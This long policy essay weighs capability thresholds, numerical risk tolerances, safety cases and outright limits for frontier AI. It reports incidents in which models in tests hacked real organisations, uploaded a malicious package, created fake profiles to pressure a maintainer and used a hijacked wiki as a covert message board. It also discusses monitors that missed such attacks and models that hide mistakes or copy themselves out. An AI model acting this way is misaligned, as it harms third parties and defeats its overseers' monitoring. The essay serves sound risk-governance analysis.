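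The narrower wording has some merit. Almost any good research tool helps a well-funded laboratory, so the old threshold could have applied to models that barely changed the risk. A team may fail, whatever else it has, if it cannot hire the one person who knows how to do a crucial step, and a model that replaces that person removes that obstacle. Mowshowitz calls this a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering no others.

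A model can add a lot of risk without replacing any experts. Suppose ten well-funded teams try each year to develop a new weapon, and each has a 1% chance of success. A model that helps their existing experts avoid dead ends might triple that chance. The expected number of successes would rise from 0.1 to 0.3 a year, or one extra success every five years, but the model would still fall short of the new threshold because it hadn't replaced any of the experts.

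Anthropic's policy now changes about as often as its models do. Anthropic lists versions that took effect on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026, the last of them a week before the Risk Report's cut-off date. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must be able to loosen a rule that proves too strict, since otherwise they would never adopt strict rules. But he wants a much higher bar for changes made while a model is approaching a threshold, and thinks companies should sometimes honour one even when they believe crossing it shouldn't count.

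If a company raises a threshold while its safeguards and the environment stay the same, either it has found a mistake in its risk estimate or it has decided to accept more risk. With a written tolerance, it could publish its old and new risk estimates and show which input it corrected. Without those estimates, readers can only compare the words "significantly" and "functionally" in the two thresholds.

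A company can hold back a model even when its thresholds don't require it to. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic intends to keep Model 2, its most capable model, for internal use, although it had not judged that the model had crossed the research threshold. Mowshowitz thinks the motive could be safety, but also that Model 2 may be too specialised to sell, or that releasing it might speed up competitors. Outsiders who don't know why a company is holding a model back can't rely on it to keep doing so.

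### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that check conversations, to block help with biological weapons. It first released models with these protections in May 2025. Until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on its models' conversations with the contractors who rate and test them. The gap covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic's policy considers.

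The cause was a setting meant for internal use that turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody had any sign that conversations were going unchecked. A developer relying on a control indicator such as "blocked requests per month" would have seen nothing wrong, because it covered only the traffic that reached the classifier.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent in the affected period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Another 378 came from exercises in which contractors deliberately try to make a model misbehave, which left 62 from other sources. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the 378. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the lapse raised real-world risk, partly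 because most of the conversations were short.

This is fairly reassuring about the past. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, finding no bad cases in a sample of 30 is still consistent with up to about 34 among the 378, and the search depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right conversations. Even so, if one contractor in a thousand had sought help with a weapon, that would be about fifty people, and it would be surprising if all of them had escaped notice.

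It says much less about what would have happened if attackers had known. In a footnote, Anthropic concedes that somebody with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. Say that the safeguards remove 90% of the uplift from a model, leaving 10%. If one attacker in ten gets hired and so has unrestricted access, the uplift that remains is

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 100% = 19%

That is almost twice the amount assumed in setting the threshold, even though working filters might cover more than 99% of the company's users. Attackers are not a random sample of users, so the share of traffic a safeguard covers can be very misleading.

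A related failure came to light in April 2026, when an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained a key to its systems. The contractors used the key to reach models they were not supposed to have, including Mythos Preview, which ran without its biological filters for about two weeks of that time. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the weakness had already been open for several weeks, which matters more for the risk than the speed of the response.

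The lapse led Anthropic to revise a published risk rating. In February, the company rated the risk from its models as very low, without considering the contractor platforms as a possible source of danger. It now rates the February risk as low. The omission lasted until somebody happened to find it, and Anthropic sensibly concludes that other undiscovered failures of this kind are now more likely.

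The correction from "very low" to "low" doesn't show how much the risk rose. Mowshowitz doubts that the two terms have strict definitions, and either a 10% increase or a tenfold increase could move a model from one to the other. Nobody can therefore use the correction to work out how much stricter a threshold or a safeguard should have been.

### What a laboratory trial can show

How much such a lapse matters depends on how much a model helps someone doing laboratory work. Test scores are a poor guide to this, so Hong and colleagues ran an experiment in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, February 2026). In the summer of 2025 they randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with access to AI models or with only the internet. The tasks together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material.

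About 5.2% of the group with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it, a difference that is not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the group without AI, but that difference could also be due to chance.

This is important evidence for anyone who had inferred large uplift from benchmarks. Models of that period already answered difficult biology questions well, but a threshold based on those answers alone would have been crossed too early, at least for novices with this much time and this kind of equipment. Unlike a quiz, the trial measures uplift, which is the quantity required for a risk model.

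But those percentages represent only four people who finished with AI and five who finished without it. With so few successes, the 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from about a fifth to nearly three, so the trial is compatible with AI having almost tripled a novice's chance of finishing. If a tolerance allowed an increase of 40%, as the invented tolerance for cyberattacks did, a trial of this size could not show that a model met it. When only about one person in fifteen succeeds, distinguishing a 40% increase from none would take thousands of participants.

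The trial is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026, because several generations have appeared since. A newer model might correct a novice's mistakes from a photograph or plan a week's work, and these abilities could matter more in the lab than extra knowledge. A sceptic can fairly reply that a lack of physical skill will remain an obstacle however good the advice gets. Repeating the trial with current models would be the best way to find out, though they too might be obsolete by the time the result appeared. A result for novices also does not transfer to trained biologists, who might know which of a model's suggestions to ignore.

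### Twice as many software flaws

By mid-November 2026, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, from the technology site Clubic. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

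The steady percentage sounds like good news, but the number of exploited flaws is what matters to a potential victim:

100,000 × 1.4% = 1,400

If the same share of flaws had been exploited in 2025, when fewer than 50,000 were recorded, attackers would have exploited fewer than 700. They therefore seem to have had at least twice that many working ways into computers. This comparison calls for some caution because an exploited flaw may affect millions of computers or hardly any, and attackers may not yet have used some of the flaws recorded this autumn.

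Recording more flaws could eventually make software safer, because someone has to find a flaw before anyone can fix it. For now, people seem to be finding flaws faster than they fix them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, published by Infosecurity Magazine in November 2026, describes VulnCheck's count of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. Of these, 217 were marked as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers.

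Suppose the extra flaws raised the chance of getting into a company's systems from 10% to 15% in the invented example of gangs attacking large companies. Expected harm would rise from $25 million to $37.5 million a year, even if the gangs were no better at writing malware. If AI is responsible for the extra flaws, as VulnCheck believes it is for most of them, the added $12.5 million alone exceeds the $10 million tolerance, and no capability threshold for malware could bring the total back within it. A developer's threshold could therefore become too loose even if its tests show no improvement in its own model.

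### Models that attacked real systems during tests

Most capability thresholds for hacking are written for cases where a criminal asks a model for help. In several incidents in 2026, nobody involved had bad intentions. Anthropic gave its models hacking exercises and told them they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and some models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July and a fourth by early September. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

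The harm required hacking skill, but it also required the faulty connection, a model that pressed on, and a failure to notice. A follow-up letter from the office of US Representative Casar states that the incidents went undetected for about three months. It also describes how Mythos 5 recognised that it might be attacking something real, then reasoned that it must be in a simulation. A more cautious model with the same ability would have stopped at that point. Anthropic's September assessment called the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

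A risk model for this route multiplies different things from a risk model for misuse:

harm per year = test runs × chance of a real connection × chance that the model attacks × damage per attack

Capability affects the last two quantities, and the developer's engineering determines the second. Halving the number of faulty connections would do as much good as halving the chance that a model attacks, and is surely easier.

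This is a rare case in which incidents could be counted. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. That figure is much less useful than it looks, because a developer needs the right denominator before using a frequency in a calculation. Casar's office complains that the company would not say which models, period or types of test the runs covered. If only 1,000 of the runs had a real connection, the rate among runs in which an attack was possible would be 3 in 1,000. If all three incidents involved the newest model, its rate would be higher still.

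Other organisations had similar trouble. An earlier letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents running on Mythos 5 attacked real people and organisations. One agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project because that would help it solve the exercise, and it created fake online profiles to pressure the person in charge of the project. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working on their tasks. They imitated an administrator's username by replacing one letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before disclosing it.

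None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but they are useful for testing the assumption behind many thresholds that danger begins when a model reaches outside users. Evaluators test models before release, often with the ordinary refusals switched off so that they can see what a model can do. A threshold that triggers safeguards only at release does not cover this period.

Anthropic cited the incidents when it raised its rating of misalignment risk from very low to low. According to The Next Web, the company also wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", and senior staff disagreed about the change. Mowshowitz would rate the risk as at least low, and leans towards medium. He asks how sure Anthropic can be that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving model, given that it missed these attacks until failures at OpenAI prompted a large review. The three-month delay is better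 evidence about the monitoring than any description of how it is supposed to work.

### When the measurements stop working

The discussion so far has assumed that a developer knows how capable its model is, which is becoming less true. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 20 November 2026), estimates that the length of software task AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. Length here is the time a skilled person would need, and a model counts as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. On new, harder tasks, the best public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours.

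To calibrate such a test, researchers pay people to do the tasks. If two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks, the work takes 3,200 hours of specialists' time. If the trend continued for another year, the 27 hours would become about 270, nearly seven working weeks, and two attempts at each of fifty tasks of that length would take 27,000 hours. The tasks that are easiest to grade also tend to be the least like real research, where much of the difficulty is deciding what is worth doing.

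Cybench is already too easy for the best models. The best models of October 2025 still failed nearly half of its tasks, but in February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported a score of about 100% when the model had thirty attempts at each task. Every leading model would now cross a threshold set at 60% on Cybench. That may be the right outcome, but the score no longer shows whether a new model is slightly or vastly better than the last one. The malware estimates from SaferAI's experts have a similar limit, since they give no figure for a model that can do more than the hardest task the experts saw.

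Anthropic reports the same problem with its own tests, the clearest of which no longer register improvements. It has introduced a replacement called CoBench, in which a model has to find the root causes of real problems from the company's past research. Model 2 solves 62.8% of them, and Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would solve about 85%. But Mythos Preview scores 54.8% and the later Mythos 5 only 50.3%, even though Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably. On the company's general capability index, Model 2 is 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. A developer could reach quite different conclusions about how close a model is to a threshold depending on which of these numbers it used.

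Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so their behaviour in a test may differ from their behaviour in use.

Once automatic tests saturate, companies rely on experts' judgement. The group MCNAIR examined Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the expertise needed for a novel weapon. That finding rested mostly on models performing poorly when experts worked with them, and the exercise may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. Even if all three had found a model useless, the true share of such experts who would find it useful could be as high as 63%, using the same 5% standard as the rule of three.

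Outside review can correct some of this, but slowly. METR's review of the July models was thorough, but it was published 113 days after the Risk Report's cut-off date, when Anthropic had already superseded those models. METR estimates that the length of task models can complete doubles in roughly that time.

### When to recalculate

Waiting for the next scheduled report would have missed most of these changes. A developer needs to decide in advance which events will make it recalculate the risk at its threshold, and who has to be told. Recalculating doesn't have to mean pausing, since the result may show that the threshold is still sound or even too strict. The events of 2026 suggest the following triggers:

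- A safeguard turns out to have been off, incomplete or easy to get around, for any group of users, including staff and contractors.
- A model comes close to the maximum score on a test that the threshold relies on, or two tests of the same ability disagree about it.
- The company rewords the threshold, replaces a test or changes the baseline.
- An experiment with real people finds more or less uplift than the risk model assumed.
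- The number of attacks, attackers or exploited software flaws leaves the range used in the calculation.
- A model causes harm, or nearly does, by a route that the risk model omits, whether or not anyone intended it.
- An internal model is clearly more capable than the latest one that the company has fully tested.
- An outside reviewer thinks that the company has plausibly crossed a threshold when the company thinks it has not.
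- About three months pass without any of these, because at the current pace a model's abilities may have changed a great deal by then.

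## Whether the missing data justify using capability thresholds alone

The argument for using capability thresholds without a numerical tolerance has four steps:

1. To apply a tolerance, a developer needs an estimate of the risk.
2. There have been no AI catastrophes, so nobody can take that estimate from a frequency.
3. Developers can measure what a model is able to do.
4. Developers should therefore base their decisions on capabilities.

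The argument also depends on the assumptions that a risk estimate is worthless unless it comes from an observed frequency, and that a developer who measures capabilities no longer has to judge how likely those capabilities are to cause harm. Both assumptions seem wrong, although there are good practical reasons to use capability thresholds anyway.

### Probability as a degree of belief

A probability can express how strongly somebody believes something. Someone who would spend at most $5 on a ticket that pays $100 if an event happens is giving that event a probability of about 5%, even if nothing like it has ever happened. Such beliefs still have to be consistent. Someone who spends $30 on that ticket and $80 on one that pays $100 if the event doesn't happen has spent $110 to receive $100, whatever happens.

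Consistency doesn't make a belief accurate, however. One expert can consistently believe that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1%, and another that it is 0.001%. Evidence is supposed to bring them together, and sometimes it does. Imagine an analyst who thinks the rate of catastrophe is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1% per model-year. Thirty comparable model-years then pass without a catastrophe. The chance of that record is

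0.9^30 ≈ 4% at the higher rate

0.999^30 ≈ 97% at the lower rate

The analyst should now be about 96% confident in the lower rate, and the estimated chance of a catastrophe in the next model-year falls from 5% to 0.5%. So a record with no catastrophes can still change the analyst's beliefs substantially.

But the same record barely distinguishes 0.1% from 0.001%. An analyst who began undecided between those two rates would be only 51% confident in the lower one after seeing it. Tolerances for catastrophes are usually this low, and by the rule of three, showing that a rate is this low would also take an impossibly long record. For now, such a low estimate depends almost entirely on the risk model and the experts who supplied its inputs.

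The missing data are the sceptics' best argument. In a public consultation that accompanied the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's survey on thresholds, one participant objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* accepts that models and expert judgement are less reliable than data from past incidents, but still counts both as legitimate ways to estimate likelihood, which seems right. Developers can still estimate risk without frequencies, but the estimates are worse, so developers should give them less weight and state them as wide ranges.

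### The judgement inside a capability threshold

No AI company has a capability threshold for explaining photosynthesis. Knowledge of plant biology could conceivably help somebody destroy crops, but companies think this is too unlikely to worry about. When they set a threshold for another ability, they have judged that serious harm from it is likely enough to matter. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* criticised companies in 2024 for seeming to consider mostly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and not how likely it was to do so. Neglecting likelihood can make a threshold too strict, because attackers may have no access to the model or society may have improved its defences.

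SaferAI argues in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* that anyone who sets a capability threshold is choosing a risk tolerance, knowingly or not. Its staff often have the same conversation about whether a company's safeguards are sufficient. One person describes an attack that could kill more than a million people, and the other estimates that there is about a 5% chance of it with those safeguards. They then have to discuss whether 5% is acceptable, which they can't determine by testing the model.

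A defender of capability thresholds could reply that people often agree on a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it. Suppose Alice thinks a model has a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe and would accept up to 2%. Bob thinks the chance is 0.01% and would accept up to 0.2%. Their risk estimates differ by a factor of 100 and their tolerances by a factor of ten, but both would release the model. If they had to settle on the numbers first, they might never agree on a threshold.

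This is an advantage, but it may not last. If somebody publishes a way around the safeguards that makes a catastrophe ten times as likely, Alice's estimate rises to 10% and she wants to withdraw the model. Bob's rises to 0.1% and he would keep it available. The threshold they agreed on gives them no way to settle whether to withdraw it. Writing down their risk estimates and tolerances wouldn't settle it either, but they would know how much of their disagreement was about the danger and how much was about the tolerance.

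SaferAI also argues that risk estimates improve once people start making them. Early estimates for nuclear plants were poor, but making them led experts to publish their methods, which outsiders then criticised, and the estimates got better. AI estimates could improve in the same way, though probably more slowly. Nuclear engineers could collect failure data on the same kinds of pump for decades, but an AI model may be obsolete before anyone has finished studying it.

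### What measurability is worth

The Frontier Model Forum defends capability thresholds as a practical way to make decisions while risk estimates remain uncertain. Staff know in advance which results will require action, so they have time to prepare safeguards. The Forum warns that decisions may become more ad hoc without them. OpenAI likewise wants the US Congress to pass "mandatory, capability-based" safety regulation.

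Capability thresholds are easy to apply for the same reason speed limits are. A police officer measures how fast a car is going and does not have to estimate the chance of a crash, and the driver can check the same number on the dashboard. But whoever chose the speed limit could use crash records to see how speed affects deaths. AI developers have no such records for catastrophes, so it is hard for them to decide where to set their thresholds.

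Measuring the capability more accurately doesn't help much with placing the threshold. Suppose that a test gives a model's ability to within a factor of 1.2, but the harm that would result from a given ability could be 30 times higher or lower than the best guess. If the two errors are independent and multiply, the combined uncertainty is a factor of about

exp(√((ln 1.2)² + (ln 30)²)) ≈ 30.1

A perfect test would reduce this only to 30. A company that publishes only the test result and its threshold omits the larger uncertainty.

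Capability tests have flaws too, and may miss a dangerous skill. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo based on an expert meeting in Oxford, points out that a model's abilities can be "jagged", with unexpected strengths next to weaknesses. A test result is therefore only a lower bound on what the model can do. But this is not a reason to prefer risk estimates, because they often use the same test results as inputs.

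This summer, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). When a company reserves a safeguard for its most capable models, underestimating a dangerous model's capability can leave that model without the safeguard.

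### False precision and convenient estimates

Critics of numerical tolerances worry that a risk estimate like 0.37% looks like a measurement even when it comes from a few experts' guesses. Managers may then treat it as safely below a limit of 0.4%, although the experts could not have told the two apart. Analysts can reduce this problem by giving a range and rounding to the nearest order of magnitude. Test scores can mislead in the same way, since a score of 62.8% may be the exact share of problems a model solved and still be a very rough guide to whether the model could replace a company's researchers.

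A worse problem is that companies have a reason to produce low estimates, and risk models give them plenty of opportunity. Suppose that an estimate multiplies five quantities and an analyst reduces each by 20%, which is well within the range of honest disagreement. The result is

0.8^5 ≈ 0.33

times the original. The estimated risk has fallen by two thirds, although no single input looks suspicious. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that companies could use the uncertainty in this way to get the answer they want, with "an added veneer of plausibility". It also argues that a tolerance chosen in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A tolerance may therefore prevent one kind of motivated reasoning while encouraging another.

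Companies have the same incentive under capability thresholds. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. A company therefore saves money if it judges that a model is not capable enough to require monitoring. It can reach that judgement by giving the model too few attempts or poor tools, or by choosing a test that misses the model's strengths. It can also reword the threshold, as Anthropic did for novel weapons. Rewording may be the easiest method because it doesn't require falsifying a result.

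Capability tests have the advantage that outsiders can repeat them. With the same model and tasks, an outsider can check whether the company's score was too low, whereas repeating an expert survey only produces a second set of opinions. But this works only if outsiders can use the model, with its safeguards switched off where necessary. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot programme was much more restrictive.

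### Combining numbers and capabilities

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* proposes a compromise in which a risk tolerance informs capability thresholds without determining them. This can make a company's thresholds more consistent. A company that sets its cyber and biological thresholds separately may unknowingly accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of a thousand deaths from one and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the same number from the other. Estimating both risks in the same units exposes the difference, and the company can then move its safety staff to where they would do more good. The estimates alone would be enough for this, as the paper concedes, but a tolerance adds a level of risk at which the company has to respond.

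The compromise also allows engineering principles that do not depend on a probability estimate. For example, a developer might require several independent layers of protection, or require that a system stop safely when something breaks. These principles help against dangers that nobody thought to include in the estimate.

Caputo and colleagues would rely more on numbers. They would divide models into risk tiers, each with its own safeguards, and define the tiers by the likelihood and severity of harm wherever analysts can estimate both. Where that is impossible, they would use scenarios. The top tier would correspond to a harmful scenario happening in full, and lower tiers to parts of it happening. They would define tiers by capabilities only where scenarios cannot be used either.

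For loss of control, hypothetical lower tiers might include a model that hides a mistake from its operators and one that copies itself to an outside server, while the top tier would be a model that nobody can shut down. Such tiers are easier to understand than a probability of 1 in 100,000. But if a company waits to see part of the scenario before it acts, it may have very little time left, and if the harm is irreversible, it could be too late. A capability test can at least give a warning before anything happens.

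The order of preference also makes capabilities the basis for decisions in the cases analysts understand least, where the link between capability and harm is also least certain. Caputo and colleagues partly address this problem by asking for larger safety buffers where measurement is poor or the possible harm is severe. That is sensible, but the less analysts understand the harm, the harder it is to know how large a buffer would be enough.

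### What the surveyed experts thought

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the survey in August 2025 with researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD. In September and October 2024, the researchers invited 379 specialists from government, companies, universities and civil society, and 166 took part. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though not everyone rated every statement.

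| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within risk thresholds | 1.44 |
| Unreliable risk estimates make risk thresholds difficult to set and apply | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about deployment | 1.22 |
| The limits of model tests make capability thresholds difficult to set and apply | 1.21 |
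| Thresholds should be numbers or numerical ranges | 0.62 |
| Risk thresholds should help to set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts were almost equally worried about unreliable risk estimates and unreliable capability tests. This weakens the case for capability thresholds when it rests mainly on developers' ability to measure capabilities. The experts also showed little enthusiasm for strict numerical risk thresholds. Their average response on whether a risk threshold should work as a strict rule for deployment was exactly zero, and about a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical.

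People in the private sector were neutral on whether capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, with an average of −0.08, while everyone else averaged 0.70. They were also less worried about the limits of capability tests. This may reflect their interests, or they may know more about the tests. The private-sector averages may also come from very few people, since all five reported in the survey are multiples of 1/12, as they would be with only 12 respondents.

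The survey is better evidence of what specialists wanted in 2024 than of what works. None of its questions directly addressed whether thresholds are a good way to govern AI. Jonas Schuett co-wrote the survey report, the Oxford memo and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, so the three are not independent support for combining risk and capability thresholds.

### Safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular kind of release or use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the aerospace, nuclear and car industries have long used safety cases. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. If tests fail to show a dangerous ability, a capability threshold lets the model go ahead with ordinary safeguards, while a safety case also requires the developer to explain why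 the tests would have found the ability if the model had it.

The developer of a model that is good at hacking might argue that safeguards block nearly all harmful requests, monitoring catches persistent attackers, and staff can cut off an account before serious damage occurs. The developer would support each claim with test results and incident records. Such an argument can cover the model's capabilities, safeguards and surroundings together, whereas a capability threshold leaves assumptions about the safeguards and surroundings unstated.

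A long argument can look stronger than it is. If a safety case needs five independent claims and the developer is 95% confident in each, the chance that all five are true is

0.95^5 ≈ 77%

There is then a 23% chance that at least one claim is false. The model might still be safe in that case, but the argument would no longer show it. With a second, independent argument of the same strength, the chance that both fail would be about 5%. But two arguments are rarely fully independent, since both may rely on the same tests or the same belief about how the model behaves when nobody is watching.

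In September 2026, OpenAI began adopting a version of this approach for training as well as deployment. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

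OpenAI's procedure has some good features. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, someone outside the team that wrote the safety case must write a dissenting report that looks for holes and assesses the risk independently. The training team must respond, and each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. OpenAI plans to pause every affected run if someone discovers a problem that may invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. A capability threshold has no comparable trigger unless the developer adds one, because a new security flaw does not change the model's test score.

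By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These reviews could catch dangers that arise before the public has access, as the break-in at Hugging Face did. But the leaders with a veto all work for OpenAI, so they are less independent than an outside regulator would be. The guidelines do give auditors access to check the argument, though how well they can check it depends largely on how complete that access is.

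A safety case still needs a risk tolerance, because somebody has to decide what "safe enough" means. Two reviewers could accept all the evidence and still disagree about the conclusion because one would accept ten times as much risk as the other. Caputo and colleagues suggest that a developer could use a safety case to show that it has reduced risk below a threshold. Without a threshold, the conclusion could be vague even if the argument is careful.

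### Outright limits on capabilities

A red line, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's survey uses the term, is a capability that is unacceptable whatever safeguards surround the model. The experts broadly supported having red lines, with an average rating of 1.01, and agreed more strongly that a company should pause development and deployment if it crosses one (1.27). In the notation used for deriving thresholds, a red line makes sense if

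R(c, m, e) > T for every available m

meaning that no set of safeguards the developer could use would bring the risk within the tolerance. A limit may be justified on this basis even if nobody can estimate the risk precisely. If the most optimistic plausible estimate for a capability is still 100 times too high, a more exact number would not change the decision. Caputo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about extremely capable models whose safeguards attackers can remove or get around.

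Supporters can also argue that a ban is simple to explain and avoids a dispute about safeguards over each new model. But they still have to justify where they draw the line. The survey report reproduces five red lines that Western and Chinese scientists proposed in 2024. One would rule out AI that can "substantially increase" people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, and another AI that can independently carry out cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses". Deciding what counts as a substantial increase requires a judgement about risk, as setting a capability threshold does.

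The proposed red line on cyberattacks already looks difficult to enforce. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, reports that, with suitable tools and access, Astra can discover new security flaws on its own and work out how to exploit them, even in many well-protected systems. Astra has arguably crossed the red line, or is very close to it. OpenAI did not forbid the ability but applied its Critical threshold, which requires stronger safeguards, and prepared the model for release. Defenders want the same ability so they can find and fix flaws, so a ban would hinder them as well as attackers.

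Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for an evidence-based discussion of whether to place the most dangerous capabilities off-limits. For AI that does AI research without human direction, Microsoft wants governments to set limits that become stricter as autonomy, capability and risk increase. This approach removes the need to find a single point at which research becomes intolerable, but someone still has to choose each step in the limits.

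OpenAI has proposed limiting how far AI can exceed human abilities, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The proposal leaves the exact limits open. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model reaches a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Companies can calculate perplexity easily, but it is an even less direct measure of harm than a hacking test, because a model may predict text better after improving at either poetry or malware.

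### Cyber misuse, biological misuse and loss of control

The choice between these options depends partly on the harm.

| | Cyber misuse | Biological misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical tolerance | Frequent incidents can correct the estimates | Estimates are possible but very rough | Likelihood and severity are both hard to estimate |
| Capability threshold alone | Misses growth in the number of attacks | Misses changes in access to materials | Misses what a model tends to do |
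| Safety case | Must allow for persistent attackers | Can use trials with people in laboratories | Must show that monitoring and containment work |
| Outright limit | Also takes a tool from defenders | May be practical if it is narrow | Avoids relying on safeguards against an irreversible harm |

Caputo and colleagues consider cybersecurity a good candidate for numerical estimates. Organisations already report attacks, so analysts have a baseline. Caputo and colleagues also expect minor harms to appear before major ones, because AI will exploit easy flaws in weak systems before difficult flaws in strong ones. That would give developers a chance to correct their estimates before a disaster.

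This reasoning was stronger in 2025 than it is now. If one model can already attack many well-protected systems, the time between minor and major harms may be short. Numbers are still useful, particularly because setting a tolerance requires the developer to consider the number of attacks as well as the model's capability. But the experts who estimated quantities for SaferAI's cyber scenarios disagreed widely, so a developer would be unwise to base a close decision on their average.

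Analysts have far fewer chances to correct their risk estimates for biological attacks than for cyberattacks. A failed break-in at a company may leave a trace in its logs, but a failed attempt to grow a virus at home may leave no record that anyone ever sees. Analysts can still estimate parts of the route to an attack, for example by comparing laboratory work with and without AI. The total risk is very uncertain, but it may be clearly too high. Even if the increase in epidemic risk forecast by the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert were ten times too large, the true increase would be more than 1 in 1,000 per year, far above most official limits for smaller disasters.

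A capability threshold is therefore a reasonable trigger for biological safeguards, provided the company also says how much risk it would accept. With a threshold, the company doesn't have to repeat a very rough risk calculation before every release. If a laboratory trial or a failure of its filters changes the estimated risk, the company can compare the new estimate with its stated tolerance. A narrow ban might also work better in biology than in cybersecurity, because few legitimate users need step-by-step help in making a pathogen more dangerous, but it would be hard to keep the ban from covering vaccine research.

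Loss of control is the hardest of the three to quantify. Caputo and colleagues note that even its severity is difficult to estimate, because the possible outcomes vary so much. Developers can count some minor failures, such as the times a model attacked a real system during testing. But nobody knows how to use that count to estimate the chance that people permanently lose control of a much more capable model, which might also hide its failures better.

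Capability is also less informative for this risk, because equally capable models may differ in how safely they behave. A safety case can address this by requiring evidence about the model's behaviour and about whether staff would notice and stop unsafe behaviour. If that evidence is poor, the developer can conclude, without estimating a probability, that it has failed to make its case.

The same standard could help set an outright limit. The first safety check in OpenAI's proposal would concern how well people can monitor a model, so developers could set the limit at the point where people can no longer reliably tell what the model is doing. OpenAI has not said how a company would pass that check, and "reliably" would need a definition that an outsider could test. If a monitor misses one dangerous action in 100 and a model attempts ten such actions a year, at least one will go undetected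 in about 10% of years, so even this limit eventually requires a decision about how much failure to accept.
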